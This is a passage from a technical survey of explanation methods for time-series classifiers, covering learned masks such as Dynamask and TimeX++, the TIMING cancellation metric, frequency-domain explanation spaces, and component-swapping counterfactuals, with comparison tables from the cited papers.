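Detected boundaries raised the score when the channels were grouped but lowered it when they were separate. Grouping the channels raised the score with either kind of segment, but it also reduced the average number of units from 41 to 24, which makes Shapley values easier to estimate. The comparison covers only one dataset and one recurrent network.

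Deletion tests can also miss the benefit of a well-placed boundary. For the classifier that needs a whole event at steps 7 to 20, fixed windows highlighted all 30 steps of the series, while correct boundaries highlighted only the event. Removing the first step chosen by the correct map destroys the event. The fixed-window map leaves the order of removal arbitrary, but if that order is random, the test still destroys the event after about two removals on average.

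## Learned masks from Dynamask to TimeX++, and the challenge from TIMING

Shapley methods group time steps because testing every combination of single steps takes too long. Learned-mask methods instead give each cell (one channel at one time step) its own number between 0 and 1. They adjust all the numbers together until the model makes nearly the same prediction from as few cells as possible. The resulting numbers form the mask, which serves as the explanation. The idea came from work on photographs.

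A hospital record with 48 hours and 32 channels has 1,536 cells, too many to adjust by trial and error. The search for a mask therefore uses the model's gradients, which is why most of these methods are not strictly model-agnostic.

### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced Dynamask, which takes its replacement values from neighbouring times. A cell with value x and mask value m becomes

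x̃ = m · x + (1 − m) · μ

Here μ is the average of the same channel over a window around that time step. At m = 1 the cell keeps its value, and at m = 0 the average replaces it. Another version blurs the series more strongly as m falls. The best mask minimises

error + λₐ · size + λ_c · roughness

- The error measures how far the prediction for the altered series is from the original one. It is a squared difference for regression and a cross-entropy for classification.
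- The size term depends on a share a of cells that the mask should keep. Dynamask sorts the mask values from lowest to highest, compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in which a share a are ones, and adds up the squared differences.
- The roughness is the sum of the absolute changes in m from each time step to the next.

In an example with one channel, four time steps and a = 0.25, suppose the mask is 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.2. Its sorted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and the target is 0, 0, 0, 1, so the size term is 0.06. The roughness is 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.9.

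The search starts with every mask value at 0.5 and typically takes 1,000 gradient steps. The weight λₐ grows about a thousandfold during the search, so the optimization first identifies the cells that matter and then pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. If the right share a is unknown, Dynamask fits masks for several values of a and keeps the mask with the smallest a whose error is acceptable.

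Crabbé and van der Schaar measured success with AUP and AUR, which average precision and recall over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Unlike AUPRC, these measures depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. AUR is the average score of the informative cells, after rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1. In one experiment, the model added up the squares of the values in a few known cells. Occlusion had a perfect AUP of 1.00, but its AUR was 0.14, compared with 0.58 for Dynamask. Occlusion separated the informative cells from the rest, but its AUR was low because it gave low scores to informative cells with small values. A method that pushes its scores towards 0 and 1 has an advantage on AUR.

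The harder test used a version of the artificial State data. Crabbé and van der Schaar counted the controlling channel as informative at every time step, not only when the hidden state changed, so a third of all cells were informative. Dynamask had an AUPRC of 0.85, Integrated Gradients had 0.79, and no other method exceeded 0.70.

*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) repeated the test and got different results, which it attributes to issues in Dynamask's original code. *TIMING* later used the same kind of data. These are the AUP values from the three papers, where Extremal Mask is Enguehard's method.

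| Explainer | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Enguehard | *TIMING* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.57 | 0.920 | 0.926 |
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.711 | 0.335 |
| Extremal Mask | – | 0.885 | 0.557 |

Integrated Gradients' precision rose from 0.56 in the first paper to 0.918 in the second. Dynamask therefore lost its lead in precision in a rerun of its own experiment, although it still had a higher AUR than the older methods in Enguehard's version.

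### Learned replacement values

Enguehard objects that a local average is a poor replacement in a series with long-range patterns. If a series has evenly spaced spikes, flattening one of them changes the input a lot, and a routine spike may look important. A better replacement would be another spike of the same kind. Extremal Mask therefore trains a recurrent network N along with the mask:

x̃ = m · x + (1 − m) · N(x)

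The method minimises |m| + |N(x)| + error, where the first two terms are the sums of the absolute mask values and replacement values. Without the second term, the network could copy the series, and the mask could then be zero everywhere without changing the prediction. But this term also penalises a replacement spike more than a flat line, which works against the example that motivated the method. Unlike FIT's generator, which learns what real series look like, this network learns only what preserves the prediction, so the objective does not encourage realistic output.

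On the MIMIC-III mortality task, Enguehard set to zero the 20% of cells that each method ranked highest. With Extremal Mask, 94.3% of predictions stayed the same, compared with 97.5% for Dynamask and 97.2% for Integrated Gradients (lower is better). A simpler version of Extremal Mask that always used zeros as replacements reached 95.1%, so three quarters of the improvement over Dynamask came without learned replacements. When the test used each patient's own average instead of zeros, both versions scored 98.1%.

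Enguehard's explanation is that zero is the average over all patients in these normalised data, while Dynamask replaces masked values with an average from the same patient. If a patient's blood pressure hardly varies, replacing it with that patient's own average removes almost no information.

The method is also sensitive to the weight on the mask's size. Raising this weight from 1 to 10 cut the AUP on State from 0.89 to 0.30 and the AUR from 0.75 to 0.16. Different settings might explain why *TIMING* reports an AUR of 0.012 for Extremal Mask on State, compared with 0.781 in Enguehard's paper.

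### One explainer for every series

Dynamask has to repeat its search for each new series. TimeX, by Queen and colleagues, trains a network on many series, and the network can then produce a mask for a new one in a single pass. To judge the masks, TimeX copies the classifier and retrains the copy on masked series, so that these resemble its training data. The copy should give each masked series the label that the original gives the full series, and series that are close together in the original's internal representation should also be close together in the copy's.

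Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *TimeX++* that copying the classifier requires its architecture and weights, which users often don't have. They also object that the explainer and the copy learn together, so the mask can come to encode the label, a problem they call signalling. For example, the explainer could keep only the first time step of every series in class A and only the last time step of every series in class B. The copy could then get every label right from the position alone, although the mask would reveal nothing about the evidence.

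Their method, TimeX++, starts from the information bottleneck, a principle that looks for the part X′ of a series X that minimises

I(X; X′) − α · I(X′; Y)

I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours a part that preserves little of the series, and the second favours one that reveals a lot about the label Y. Both are hard to estimate for long series, and signalling scores well on both, so TimeX++ replaces them. In place of the second, it requires the original classifier to give the altered series the same label as the full one. This classifier doesn't change during training, so it can't learn a code.

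For the first term, TimeX++ substitutes a penalty on the probability π of keeping each cell:

π · log(π / r) + (1 − π) · log((1 − π) / (1 − r))

It adds a smoothness term like Dynamask's. The penalty is lowest when the probability π equals the constant r. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which extends TimeX++, uses r = 0.5 by default for attributions. At that setting, the penalty is zero for π = 0.5 and 0.69 for both π = 0 and π = 1. Keeping a cell therefore incurs the same penalty as dropping it, so the penalty doesn't favour small masks.

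TimeX++ trains a second network to generate a complete new series from the original series and the mask, so that the classifier doesn't receive a series with gaps. As a reference, it also makes a noisy version of the original by filling the dropped cells with random noise that matches each cell's mean and variance across the dataset. Training applies one penalty if the generated series differs too much from this noisy version and another if it departs from the distribution of real data.

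Zheng and colleagues tested TimeX++ with a transformer on five datasets for which the correct explanations are known. It had the highest AUPRC on all five. On heartbeat recordings, it scored 0.660, compared with 0.472 for TimeX and 0.418 for Integrated Gradients. But its lead over Integrated Gradients depends on the classifier. On an artificial dataset called FreqShapes, TimeX++ scored higher than Integrated Gradients with the transformer (0.891 vs. 0.752) but lower with a convolutional network (0.913 vs. 0.991).

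The extension also produces counterfactuals, which are altered series that the classifier assigns to a different class. TimeX++ changes only the cells the mask selects. On recordings of brain activity, it reached the target class in 95% of cases by changing 14% of the cells. Two rival methods always reached the target class, but one changed 79% of the cells and the other nearly 100%.

### Do the altered series look real?

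Zheng and colleagues used three measures to compare the altered series with the real ones. Kernel density estimation fits a smooth probability density to the real series and measures how likely the altered ones are under it. KL divergence compares the distributions of the real and altered series. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages of many features of the two sets and is zero if the distributions match. The table shows the results for SeqComb-UV, an artificial dataset with one channel.

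| Values in the dropped cells | Log-density (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | MMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| Means | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Random noise | −100.1 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| TimeX++ | −57.9 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

TimeX++ did best on all three measures for the other three datasets, but here random noise had by far the lowest MMD. That noise ignores neighbouring values, so a low MMD evidently doesn't guarantee realistic transitions. The KL divergence result is not fully independent, because TimeX++ minimises a KL divergence during training. The comparison also covers only simple fillings, not the replacement values of Dynamask or Extremal Mask.

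Keeping the generated series close to real data improved the explanations less than keeping it close to the noisy version. When Zheng and colleagues dropped the penalty for departing from real data, the AUPRC fell from 0.891 to 0.830 on FreqShapes and from 0.660 to 0.642 on the heartbeats. When they dropped the penalty for departing from the noisy version, it fell to 0.194 and 0.152 respectively. Without that second penalty, the generator can preserve the label without using the cells in the mask.

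### Sparse concepts, and what access each method needs

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mask with learned concepts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, in which one network describes a series as a list of concept strengths, most of them zero, and another rebuilds the series from that list. A concept counts as active only if its strength exceeds a learned threshold. Training penalises reconstruction error and the number of active concepts. To explain a prediction, TimeSAE changes a concept, rebuilds the series and records how the model's output changes.

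Oublal and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks two concepts by their true effects if the series rebuilt by the autoencoder are accurate enough. FIT's explanations similarly depend on the quality of its generator.

The methods differ in how much access to the model they need:

| Method | Work for each new series | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask, Extremal Mask | A new search | Gradients |
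| TimeX | One pass after training | Architecture and weights |
| TimeX++ | One pass after training | Gradients during training |
| TimeSAE | One pass to find the concepts, then queries | Outputs, and probably gradients during training |

Both TimeX++ papers call the classifier a black box, but the explainer is trained by gradient descent on a loss that includes the classifier's output, so gradients must pass through the classifier. Oublal and colleagues state that TimeSAE needs no access to the model's internals, but part of its training loss depends on the model's outputs for altered series, and ordinary gradient descent on that part would also need the model's gradients.

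Training TimeX++ once makes its later explanations much faster to produce. On a dataset of boiler sensors, training took 3 to 15 minutes per data split, after which TimeX++ produced explanations about 4,000 times faster than Dynamask and 136 times faster than Integrated Gradients.

### Effects that cancel

Most removal tests of these methods remove many cells at once and compare the predictions before and after. *TIMING* argues that this hides effects that cancel out. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.5 probability of dying, one measurement raises this probability by 0.3, and another lowers it by 0.3. Removing both at once leaves the probability at 0.5, as if neither mattered. Removing them one after the other takes it from 0.5 to 0.2 and back to 0.5, and the sizes of the two changes add up to 0.6.

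*TIMING* therefore proposes a measure called cumulative prediction difference (CPD):

CPD = Σ ‖F(x↑ₖ) − F(x↑ₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k = 0 to K − 1

F is the list of class probabilities, and x↑ₖ is the series without the k cells with the largest absolute attributions. The double bars mean the sum of absolute changes in all class probabilities. With two classes, each change of 0.3 counts twice, so the example has a CPD of 1.2. A higher CPD is better. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but removes the cells with the smallest absolute attributions first, so a lower CPP is better.

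The next table compares MIMIC-III results on CPD and on an older measure, the share of predictions that stay the same after the top 10% of cells are removed. ContraLSP is the method from *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*.

| Explainer | Unchanged predictions (lower is better) | CPD for the top 50 cells (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Mask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
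| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| Integrated Gradients, by absolute score | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |

The last two rows rank the same attributions in different orders. Sorting by signed score puts the cells that support the prediction first, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. This change alone beat every newer method on the older measure. That measure is still reasonable for finding which cells support a prediction, but it is unfair to methods that rank supporting and opposing cells together.

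Integrated Gradients also had a higher CPD than the three newer methods on all six real datasets. These results are for removing 10% of the cells and replacing them with zeros:

| Dataset | Extremal Mask | ContraLSP | TimeX++ | Integrated Gradients | TIMING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | 0.305 | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.549 | 0.597 |
| PAM (physical activity) | 0.380 | 0.059 | 0.070 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
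| Boiler (simulated sensors) | 0.400 | 0.496 | 0.208 | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Epilepsy (brain activity) | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Wafer (chip production) | 0.202 | 0.121 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer (power demand) | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.216 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

### A different path for Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients moves from a baseline x′ to the actual series x in a straight line. The attribution of a cell is

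(x − x′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x dα

where the factor outside the integral and the derivative refer to that cell, and F is the probability of the predicted class. The attributions of all cells add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

With a baseline of zero, all values grow in proportion along the path, so a heartbeat at the halfway point has its normal shape at half its height. The method therefore never tests the model on a beat with one part missing and the rest intact, and the training data may not include heartbeats this small.

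TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values while it raises the other cells from zero to theirs. It scores only the raised cells and averages each cell's score over many choices of segments. On MIMIC-III, it kept 50 segments, each covering 10 to 48 hours of one channel. It draws new segments at every step of this increase instead of repeating the whole calculation for each choice, so an explanation takes about 0.04 seconds.

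For a model that multiplies two values, 2 and 3, Integrated Gradients increases both from zero and gives each a score of 3, so the scores add up to the output of 6. TIMING randomly holds some values fixed. When the second value stays at 3 while the first grows, the first scores 2 × 3 = 6. If this happens in half of the random choices, the first value's score averages 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6. The second value also averages 4.5, so the total is 9 instead of 6. TIMING gives up completeness to score each value in a more realistic context.

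Respecting temporal structure helped only a little on MIMIC-III. For the top 50 cells, CPD was 0.342 with Integrated Gradients, up to 0.354 when single random cells kept their values, and 0.366 with segments. When the test used averages instead of zeros, these values were 0.172, 0.175 and 0.177, each with a standard error of 0.011. The gain was much larger on the boiler and wafer data.

### Which gains hold up under both measures

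CPD also has weaknesses. It adds up every change in the model's prediction, including changes caused by unrealistic jumps in the input, and these changes can never cancel out. Averaging the results over all series can hide differences between classes. Integrated Gradients uses zeros as its baseline, so the test with zeros favours it, although it kept its lead over the three newer methods when the test used averages instead. *TIMING* itself warns that a method could inflate its CPD by deliberately alternating between positive and negative cells.

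The most robust claim for learned masks is that Extremal Mask outperforms Dynamask. On MIMIC-III, it did better on both the older measures and CPD (0.204 against Dynamask's 0.052). It also did better on the artificial Switch-Feature data, with an AUP of 0.978 against 0.362 and a CPD of 0.174 against 0.069. On State, however, their CPD values were almost equal.

TimeX++ clearly outperforms TimeX on the datasets with known answers, but its advantage is less certain on MIMIC-III. There, TimeX had the higher CPD with a recurrent network (0.064 to 0.027) and a transformer, while TimeX++ had the higher CPD with a convolutional network. FIT and WinIT, which led the deletion tests in their own papers, scored 0.015 and 0.020, about the same as feature occlusion at 0.016.

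Whether learned masks explain models better than Integrated Gradients depends on the measure. On Switch-Feature, Extremal Mask and ContraLSP had the highest AUP, at 0.978 and 0.970, compared with 0.918 for Integrated Gradients, but Integrated Gradients had the higher CPD. *TIMING* attributes such reversals to models that don't use the planted information as intended. TIMING's improvement over Integrated Gradients also depends on the measure. After 20% of the cells were removed on MIMIC-III, 97.5% of predictions stayed the same with TIMING and 97.4% with Integrated Gradients.

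Cancellation can't explain every disagreement. On the wafer data, Zheng and colleagues found that removing the 10% of cells ranked highest by TimeX++ lowered the classifier's performance to about 0.40, compared with 0.99 after removing random cells. *TIMING* reports a CPD of 0.000 for the same method, dataset and share of cells. The total change can't exceed the sum of the step-by-step changes, so removing all the cells at once in that experiment must also have had almost no effect. The two studies used different classifiers, a transformer and a recurrent network, and trained their explainers separately. Either difference could matter more here than the choice of measure.

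## When the evidence is a frequency and not a moment

Most of the methods described so far score time steps or groups of them. These scores help little if the model responds to a property of the whole series, such as how fast it oscillates.

Suppose a classifier separates slow oscillations from fast ones and receives a sine wave of amplitude 1, with 200 time steps and a whole number of cycles. The Fourier transform rewrites the series as a list of coefficients that measure the strength of each frequency. The coefficient at the wave's own frequency has a size of 100. Setting one time step to zero changes that coefficient by at most 1, or 1%. Setting the coefficient and its mirror image in the list to zero removes the whole wave.

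A map over time steps therefore spreads credit thinly over the whole series. If it assigns credit in proportion to how much each step adds to the coefficient, the average step gets 0.5%, and steps at the peaks and troughs get 1%. A reader can't tell from the map whether the wave's frequency or the height of its peaks mattered.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi report in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* that saliency methods fail systematically when the evidence is a dominant frequency or a trend. A milder version of the problem occurs with images, for example when a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

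### Explaining a transformed series

Rezaei and Liu leave both the model and the explainer unchanged and transform the input between them. If F is a reversible transform and M is the model, the explainer works on

M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z))

where z = F(x) is the transformed series. The explainer hides part of z, the inverse transform F⁻¹ turns the result back into an ordinary series, and the model makes its prediction from that. Nobody has to retrain the model, and occlusion, LIME and SHAP still need only queries. Rezaei and Liu call each choice of F an explanation space, and they propose five:

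| Space | What the explainer scores | What zero means | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One frequency over the whole series | No such oscillation | Engine noise |
| Time-frequency | One frequency during one short window | No such oscillation at that time | Speech |
| Min-zero | One time step, after a shift that makes the lowest value zero | The series is at its minimum | Power use, counts of events |
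| Difference | The change from one step to the next | No change | Heartbeats, series with a strong trend |
| Decomposition | One component, such as a trend or a cycle | No such component | Long series with trends and seasons |

In all five, zero means something is absent, whereas in a rescaled series it is the average value. The user still has to know which kind of absence suits the data. A flat line means "nothing is happening" in a heartbeat recording, but a steady temperature may be the signal a model responds to.

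Removing one unit can also change values elsewhere in the series. In difference space, the series 0, 0, 5, 5 becomes 0, 0, 5, 0. Setting the 5 to zero and converting back gives 0, 0, 0, 0, which changes every value from the third onward.

To compare the spaces, Rezaei and Liu set all units with non-negligible attributions to zero and counted how often the predicted class changed. They also measured sparsity, which is 0 for a uniform map and 1 for a map with a single highlighted unit. These are the results for occlusion on a ResNet, with sparsity in brackets:

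| Data | Time | Frequency | Time-frequency | Difference | Min-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine noise (FordA) | 57% (0.24) | 85% (0.88) | 96% (0.91) | 52% (0.34) | 52% (0.87) |
| Spoken digits (AudioMNIST) | 94% (0.67) | 97% (0.62) | 100% (0.94) | 93% (0.75) | 81% (0.94) |
| Heartbeats (ECG5000) | 95% (0.28) | 75% (0.50) | – | 100% (0.75) | 100% (0.45) |

On the heartbeats, the share of changed predictions rose from 3% in the time domain to 98% in difference space for KernelSHAP, and from 1% to 74% for LIME.

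The pattern fits the intended uses, but the test is lenient. It removes units in the same space as the explanation, so a space can score well because removing units there does more damage. Flattening a whole heartbeat would probably change most predictions, whatever the explainer had found. On the FordA engine noise, seven of the nine explainers changed 51% or 52% of predictions in the time domain. FordA has two classes of similar size, so a classifier that put every emptied series in the same class would produce about the same result.

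Sparsity can also mislead. Rezaei and Liu expected difference space to suit GunPoint, the dataset of hand movements, but the frequency maps were sparser. They suspect this is because the series contain only a few low frequencies, which would make almost any frequency map sparse.

### When two maps show different things

Rezaei and Liu initially recommended using the sparsest space for explanations. In *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) argue that a single space can miss part of what a model relies on. A model that forecast pedestrian counts relied on both the latest count and a regular cycle. The time map showed its reliance on the latest count, but the frequency map was needed to show the cycle.

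They detect such cases with the uncertainty principle, which limits how concentrated a series and its Fourier transform can both be. For a series of N steps,

(non-zero time steps) × (non-zero frequencies) ≥ N

If a time map is non-zero at 10 of 200 steps, its Fourier transform must have at least 20 non-zero frequencies. A separately computed frequency map with only two non-zero frequencies therefore can't represent the same feature. Real maps contain few exact zeros, so Rezaei and colleagues use a version of the rule that allows for small values.

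They tested the rule on artificial series with a short shape, a dominant frequency or both. With DeepLIFT on a ResNet, the two maps for one class broke the limit in 76% of series with both features and at most 2% of series with only one. In the other class, they never broke it. Occlusion didn't follow the expected pattern. Its maps broke the limit in 8% to 10% of series with both features and up to 22% of series with only one. Breaking the limit shows that the two maps highlight different things, but not that the model uses both.

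LIME's maps broke the limit almost everywhere, because the implementation allows only a few units per explanation. When the evidence was a sine wave, LIME highlighted a handful of arbitrary time steps. Adding up the maps from 100 runs with different random seeds recovered the whole wave.

### Inspection layers and random masks

In a close predecessor to Rezaei and Liu's wrapper, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, 2023) place two layers in front of a trained network. The first transforms the series into frequencies, and the second transforms it back. The prediction stays the same, but an explainer can score the frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues state that the layers work with any explainer of single predictions, and they tested several, although Rezaei and Liu describe the method as limited to one, layer-wise relevance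 propagation (LRP).

They prefer LRP because it is cheap. LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the units that produced it. Once it has a score Rₙ for each time step xₙ, the score of frequency k follows directly:

Rₖ = rₖ · Σ cos(2πkn/N − φₖ) · Rₙ/xₙ

Here rₖ and φₖ are the strength and phase of that frequency, and the sum runs over all time steps. The frequency scores add up to the same total as the time scores. The method needs no extra queries, but it needs access to the network's internals.

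In the most convincing test, Vielhaben and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding low-pitched noise to every recording of a spoken "zero" before training a network on the data. The network then labelled 98% of recordings with this noise as "zero", whatever the digit. In the time map, the only visible sign of the shortcut was some credit on the silence before and after the word. The frequency map put the credit below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

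They also examined a heartbeat classifier with an accuracy of 95.3%. In one normal beat, the time map highlighted the tall spike, as a cardiologist would expect. But the frequency map assigned much of the importance to frequency zero, which is the average level of the signal. This component scored highest in 44.3% of all test beats, and they concluded that the network had learned a shortcut. A component's score also grows with its size, so shifting the beats up or down and checking whether the predictions change would be a more direct test.

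*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) does the same using only queries to the model. It applies RISE's random masks to the frequencies, removing a random half of them, then converts the rest back into a series and averages the model's outputs as RISE does for pixels.

Brüsch and colleagues tested FreqRISE on an artificial task in which a network had to detect which of four frequencies were present among up to 50 sine waves. All the methods found the right frequencies when the training data had little noise. For a network trained on noisy data, FreqRISE still found 100%, compared with 63.8% for LRP and 52.4% for Integrated Gradients. Its raw maps were cluttered, because an average over random samples is almost never exactly zero. Brüsch and colleagues removed the clutter by keeping only the top 0.3% of scores. That leaves about four of the 1,281 frequencies, which is the largest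 number that can matter in this task. A user who didn't already know the answer couldn't have chosen the cut-off so well.

A deletion test on recordings of spoken digits compared results for two networks, one that recognised the digit and one that recognised the speaker's sex. Lower values are better.

| Explainer | Digit, time | Digit, frequency | Digit, time-frequency | Sex, time | Sex, frequency | Sex, time-frequency |
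|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| LRP | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| RISE or FreqRISE | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

Random masks performed worst in the time domain and best in the frequency domain, though their lead was tiny when the task was to classify the speaker's sex. They required 10,000 queries to the model per explanation.

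Removing single frequencies also has a technical flaw, which Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) point out in *FLEXtime* and which affects their own earlier method. The Fourier transform of a one-second recording has coefficients only at whole numbers of cycles per second. A tone at 5.5 cycles per second spreads across many of them, so deleting one coefficient leaves most of the tone and can add artefacts. FLEXtime splits the series into broader frequency bands and learns a mask over them, but learning the mask requires the model's gradients.

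### Locating a moment or locating a frequency

The digit network did best with time-frequency units because a spoken word is a sequence of sounds in which both pitch and order matter. The short-time Fourier transform, which LIMESegment also uses, provides these units by transforming one window of the series at a time.

A longer window separates frequencies more finely but reveals much less about when they occurred. A half-second window can separate frequencies about 2 Hz apart, and a five-second window can separate frequencies 0.2 Hz apart. Vielhaben and colleagues measured the effect of this trade-off on series of 2,560 steps in which the waves lasted from start to finish. The table shows the share of positive credit that went to the right frequencies.

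| Window | Share on the right frequencies |
|---|---|
| 256 steps | 0.36 |
| 640 steps | 0.67 |
| 1,280 steps | 0.80 |
| Whole series | 0.94 |

Short windows had nothing to offer here, since there was no moment to find.

Single cells of a time-frequency grid are poor units for the same reason as single time steps. Wang, Zhang and Li (2025), in *TF-LIME*, show that a steady 50 Hz tone fills a strip of the grid that runs through every window and leaks into the neighbouring frequencies. Removing the tone means removing the whole strip. TF-LIME therefore groups the cells into blocks before it applies LIME:

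1. Find the strongest frequencies in each window.
2. Group peaks of similar frequency and strength, and split a group wherever it is interrupted in time.
3. Widen each group to higher and lower frequencies until the energy drops off.
4. Divide the rest of the grid into small blocks of equal size.

LIME then switches random blocks off, converts each altered grid back into a series and fits its usual surrogate, here with 500 altered versions.

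Wang and colleagues added tones of 5, 20 and 40 Hz to either half of a five-second series, with one class for each of the 64 possible arrangements. TF-LIME had an AUPRC of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for LIME on single cells and 0.57 for LRP. With more noise, TF-LIME scored 0.75 and LIME 0.59. These data suit TF-LIME because its blocks are rectangles, and a tone that starts and stops abruptly is almost a rectangle on the grid. On recordings of real heartbeats, its lead over LRP was smaller, at 0.49 to 0.47. The correct answer is also less certain for those recordings, because the evidence in them was not added by the researchers.

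### Replacing an oscillation with a real one

All of these methods remove a frequency without replacing it. A counterfactual explanation, like those from the extension of TimeX++, instead alters the input until the predicted class changes, ideally keeping the input realistic and close to the original. In tabular data, this might mean raising an applicant's income until the model approves the loan. The survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) notes that changing one moment of a series may require matching changes at other moments to keep the pattern realistic.

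Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues (2026), in *IMFACT*, avoid editing individual moments by swapping whole oscillations:

1. Find the training series of the target class that is closest to the one being explained.
2. Split both into components, from the fastest oscillation to the slowest, plus a remaining trend. The technique, empirical mode decomposition, draws one curve through the peaks and one through the troughs, subtracts their average, and repeats this until a single oscillation is left. It then does the same with the remainder.
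3. Replace one component at a time with its counterpart from the other series, and query the model after each swap.
4. Stop when the prediction changes to the target class.

An attribution might show that the fast vibration in a motor's recording contributed most to the model's label of "healthy", but not what sort of vibration would have led to "faulty". IMFACT returns a recording that has the same slow movement but a faulty motor's fast vibration, and that the model labels "faulty". An engineer can compare the two recordings and judge whether the difference in fast vibration should matter.

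Schlegel and colleagues tested IMFACT on 50 recordings of motor vibrations and 50 of fruit flies' wingbeats, using one small convolutional network per dataset. Distance measures how far the counterfactuals are from the originals. For methods that sometimes failed, it covers only the successful attempts.

| Method | Motors, success | Motors, distance | Flies, success | Flies, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
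| IMFACT | 100% | 18.9 | 100% | 0.92 |
| Native Guide | 100% | 20.8 | 100% | 0.87 |
| Glacier | 100% | 8.8 | 36% | 3.55 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 58% | 14.8 | 30% | 1.07 |

IMFACT and Native Guide both succeeded every time on both datasets, although the paper calls IMFACT the only method to do so. IMFACT's clearer advantage is speed, at 0.4 seconds per motor recording against Native Guide's 7.2. Its perfect success rate is also less impressive than it looks, because if IMFACT replaces every component, the result is the other series on top of the original trend, which most classifiers would assign to the target class.

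According to the paper's abstract, IMFACT outperforms two rival methods when it first swaps the components whose variance differs most between classes. In the detailed results, this strategy was the slowest and moved furthest from the original series. On the motors, its best distance was 25.5, compared with 13.5 for a strategy that swaps only the most and least different components. The paper's recommended default, which starts with the components whose frequency content differs most between the two series, had a distance of 16.2.

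IMFACT changed practically 100% of the time steps, as expected, because each component runs through the whole series. Its explanations are therefore short only as a list of components. That list can mislead, because the third component of one series may not be the same physical vibration as the third component of another. Swapping components one at a time doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, and a different neighbour can lead to a different explanation. Each component comes from a real recording, but perhaps no real motor has ever produced the combination. *ConceptCF* (2026) also searches over components of a decomposed series, using a genetic algorithm, so it can express a change in terms of global properties such as periodicity.

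## Events as the units of explanation: LOMATCE and L2GTX

Unlike a frequency, a time step changes meaning when a recording begins a little earlier or later. This matters most when a user asks how a model treats a whole class instead of a single recording. Suppose a classifier labels a motor "faulty" whenever its recording contains a tall spike, which falls at step 40 in one recording and at step 55 in another. Each recording's saliency map is correct, with a score of 1 at the spike and 0 everywhere else. Averaging the two maps gives 0.5 at both steps, as if the model relied on two separate moments. If the spikes in many recordings are spread evenly over 30 steps, the average map is flat at about 0.03 across those steps, and a reader can't tell that there was a spike.

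Averaging the maps of many photographs would also blur a dog, but a viewer could still recognise the dog in each individual map. One remedy for time series is to describe each series as a set of named events, such as a peak or a rise, and compare the events across recordings.

### The same series in three positions

An explainer may also score the same readings differently when their position in the window changes. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) tested this in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* because models often process a long recording in overlapping windows, where the same reading can come late in one window and early in the next.

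They took series from five single-channel datasets, including heartbeats and electricity demand, and placed each one in a larger grid with four channels and two thirds more time steps. The real series sat at the beginning, middle or end of one channel, and random noise filled the rest. They trained three kinds of network on all three versions and compared how each explainer ranked the readings of the real series in each position. Kendall's τ, which measures the agreement between two rankings, is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are the averages over the five datasets:

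| Explainer | LSTM | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Ablation | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The LSTM's maps were consistent because they assigned most of the importance to the last time steps, regardless of where the real series was. On one dataset, permutation reached a τ of 0.94, although its top-ranked cells covered at most 4% of the real series.

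The low values for the other two networks are harder to interpret, because Kendall's τ gives every pair of readings equal weight. If two maps of a 24-step series both rank the same spike first and order the other 23 steps at random, τ averages only 0.08. The networks may also have treated the three positions differently, in which case their maps should differ. The study did not include LIME or SHAP, but its results are still a good reason not to compare scores step by step across windows.

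### Rises, falls, peaks and troughs

Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024), in *A global model-agnostic rule-based XAI method based on Parameterized Event Primitives*, describe a series through four kinds of event, following an approach that Mohammed Waleed Kadous published in 1999. Each event primitive has a few parameters:

| Event | Parameters | In the series 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Start, duration, average slope | Starts at step 2, lasts 2 steps, slope 1.5 |
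| Fall | Start, duration, average slope | Starts at step 4, lasts 2 steps, slope −1.5 |
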